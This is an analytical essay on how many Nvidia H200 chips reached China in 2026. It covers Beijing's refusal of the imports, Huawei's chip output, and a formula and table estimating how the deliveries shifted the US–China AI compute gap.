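According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Chinese commentators had argued about whether to buy the best available American chips or rely on domestic ones. Those in favour of buying argued that China would otherwise fall badly behind the United States in AI. Even the state-run *Securities Times* reported that chips like the H100 and H200 were still better suited to training-heavy work.

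Each H200 that Beijing turned away left a Chinese laboratory with less compute and did not help Huawei that year, because Huawei was already selling every chip it could make. This makes the argument for refusing the chips less clear.

Beijing's policy makes more sense as a way to improve Huawei's software, since laboratories that can buy H200s have little reason to help with it. In a footnote to its forecast, the Institute for Progress had accepted that cutting off American chips might lead Beijing to give more of Huawei's chips to expert users such as DeepSeek, who could improve the software. But it thought this was happening anyway, and that better software would be of little use while Huawei could not make enough chips. DeepSeek's release of its Ascend software in the autumn supports the first point, and Huawei's memory shortage supports the second.

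The sudden stop on the H20 in 2025 also gave Beijing reason to doubt that American supplies would last. A company that planned around the H200 would have risked another sudden stop, and Nvidia stopped shipping the chip in November 2026, ten months after the rule took effect. Beijing's own refusal may have been a reason for the halt, so the halt does not prove that its doubts were correct.

The import licences suggest that Beijing wanted to limit the damage to its laboratories. About 10,000 H200s would help a large company without replacing domestic chips in most of its data centres. Requiring companies to keep the rest of their allowance outside the mainland would have let them use American hardware abroad while Huawei kept most of the Chinese market.

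Laboratories mostly made up for the missing H200s with other sources they already had. ByteDance planned to rent far more computing power in Malaysia than 10,000 H200s could supply, and DeepSeek turned to Huawei. Nvidia's accounts give some indication of how much American hardware Chinese companies were getting by other routes. According to Inquisitr, customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October, or about $11 billion. Licensed Hopper chips made up less than a quarter of that. The rest may include gaming graphics cards and equipment that Chinese companies operate in other countries, but the published total does not separate them.

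The November rule on remote access threatened the most important of these alternatives. According to a ServerNews headline, Tencent expected the rule to set everyone back but help the Chinese chip industry. If so, the rule gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei in the same week that Nvidia gave up on selling to them.

### How much compute arrived

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's chips for 2026 would equal about 880,000 H100s, which is almost exactly the number of chips BIS licensed. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, and AMD's chip is about a third more powerful. If all the licensed chips had arrived, they would have given China as much new computing power as Huawei's factories did in the whole year, or slightly more.

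The formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of what the deliveries were worth in time. China's compute is uncertain, but Huawei's 2026 output and the million or so H100s' worth of restricted Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis counted come to about 1.9 million H100s. If n more chips of the same power arrive, China's compute grows by a factor of 1 + n / 1.9 million, and the delay falls by

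ln(1 + n / 1.9 million) / ln(G × A) years,

with G (the yearly growth in training compute) at 4 and A (the yearly gain from better methods) at 3 or 6, as before. The first row of the table assumes that "several" companies means five.

| Number of H200s | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Reduction in the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000, held by large internet companies | 6% | 3 to 4 days |
| 140,000, sold by late October | 16% | 8 to 11 days |
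| 600,000, stored in Hong Kong | 68% | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 880,000, licensed by May | 100% | 6 to 8 weeks |
| 3 million, McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 340% | 16 to 20 weeks |

These are probably overestimates, because the starting figure of 1.9 million leaves out rented chips, older legal imports and chips from other Chinese designers. The calculation also assumes that a laboratory can use the new chips immediately.

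China therefore received too few H200s to measurably change the national gap. Epoch AI's two ways of measuring that gap differed by a month and a half in January 2026, several times the effect of all the chips sold by October. Even the effect of the full licensed quantity would have been hard to detect. Only around McGuire's three million chips would have had a clearly detectable effect, and the January rule had already excluded that many.

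A single company could gain more than the national figures suggest. With 10,000 H200s, a laboratory could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 12 days. That many chips would have increased DeepSeek's compute by half, judging by what Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors in May. But the chips went mainly to large internet companies, which already had more hardware. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would occupy 10,000 H200s for about 13 months.

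The outcome was close to the Institute for Progress's scenario without any sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips had about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's. Adding 140,000 H200s to the Chinese side reduces that ratio to about 23. Adding all the licensed chips would have reduced it to 13, and adding three million would have reduced it to six. The institute's no-sales ratio of 21 is not exactly comparable because it also counted other manufacturers, but the year clearly did not resemble any of its scenarios with unlimited sales.

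### What the year could test

The H200s also arrived too late to explain the models that Chinese laboratories released in 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, when there had been "very few" shipments and Beijing had not yet approved the first reported imports, so Trump's decision cannot explain K3's strong results. Any effect from the August deliveries would probably appear in models released in 2027, and would be hard to separate from the effects of the new limits on renting.

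The main argument against the sales remains untested. McGuire and the institute said that large numbers of H200s would help China catch up, but China did not receive large numbers. Sales did not reach even the Carnegie Endowment's benchmark of "a few hundred thousand". McGuire and the institute may have been right about what the chips could do, but they expected Chinese demand to determine how many arrived, and for most of the year the Chinese government did.

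The institute's narrower prediction, that selling chips would not persuade China to slow its own chip programme, held up. Beijing was so committed to the programme that it turned away better chips than Huawei could make. But the institute had expected the sales and the programme to proceed together, while Beijing apparently saw the two as competing.

Events in 2026 did more damage to the case for selling. Its supporters had assumed that the United States could choose how dependent China would be, but a plan to overwhelm Huawei with American chips cannot work if Beijing stops them at the border. Supporters could reply that Beijing probably would not have blocked the H200 unless it also believed that sales would weaken Huawei. That is a reasonable point about the mechanism, but it makes the policy look less practical, because the more effective the policy seemed likely to be, the more reason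 Beijing had to refuse the chips. Supporters could also reply that the offer came too late, since James's article describes domestic chips as already cornering the Chinese market by August. An earlier offer might have gone better, but nobody can now test that.

The year was a better test of the forecast that scarcity would widen the gap. So few H200s got through that Chinese laboratories had almost the same supply of chips in 2026 as if Trump had never approved the sales. Richard Clode predicted divergence in January, when H200 sales looked likely. Since few of those sales happened, they would not explain the result if he turned out to be wrong. Chinese laboratories still had access to rented and smuggled Nvidia chips, which probably added much more to Chinese compute than the licensed ones did.

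The chips in Hong Kong could still change this if Beijing let them in. It is unclear whether Nvidia's halt covers chips that have already left the United States, or whether Congress would tolerate their delivery after the November disclosures. By the formula, they would shorten the Chinese delay by five or six weeks. One good model release can change Epoch AI's measured gap by more than that.
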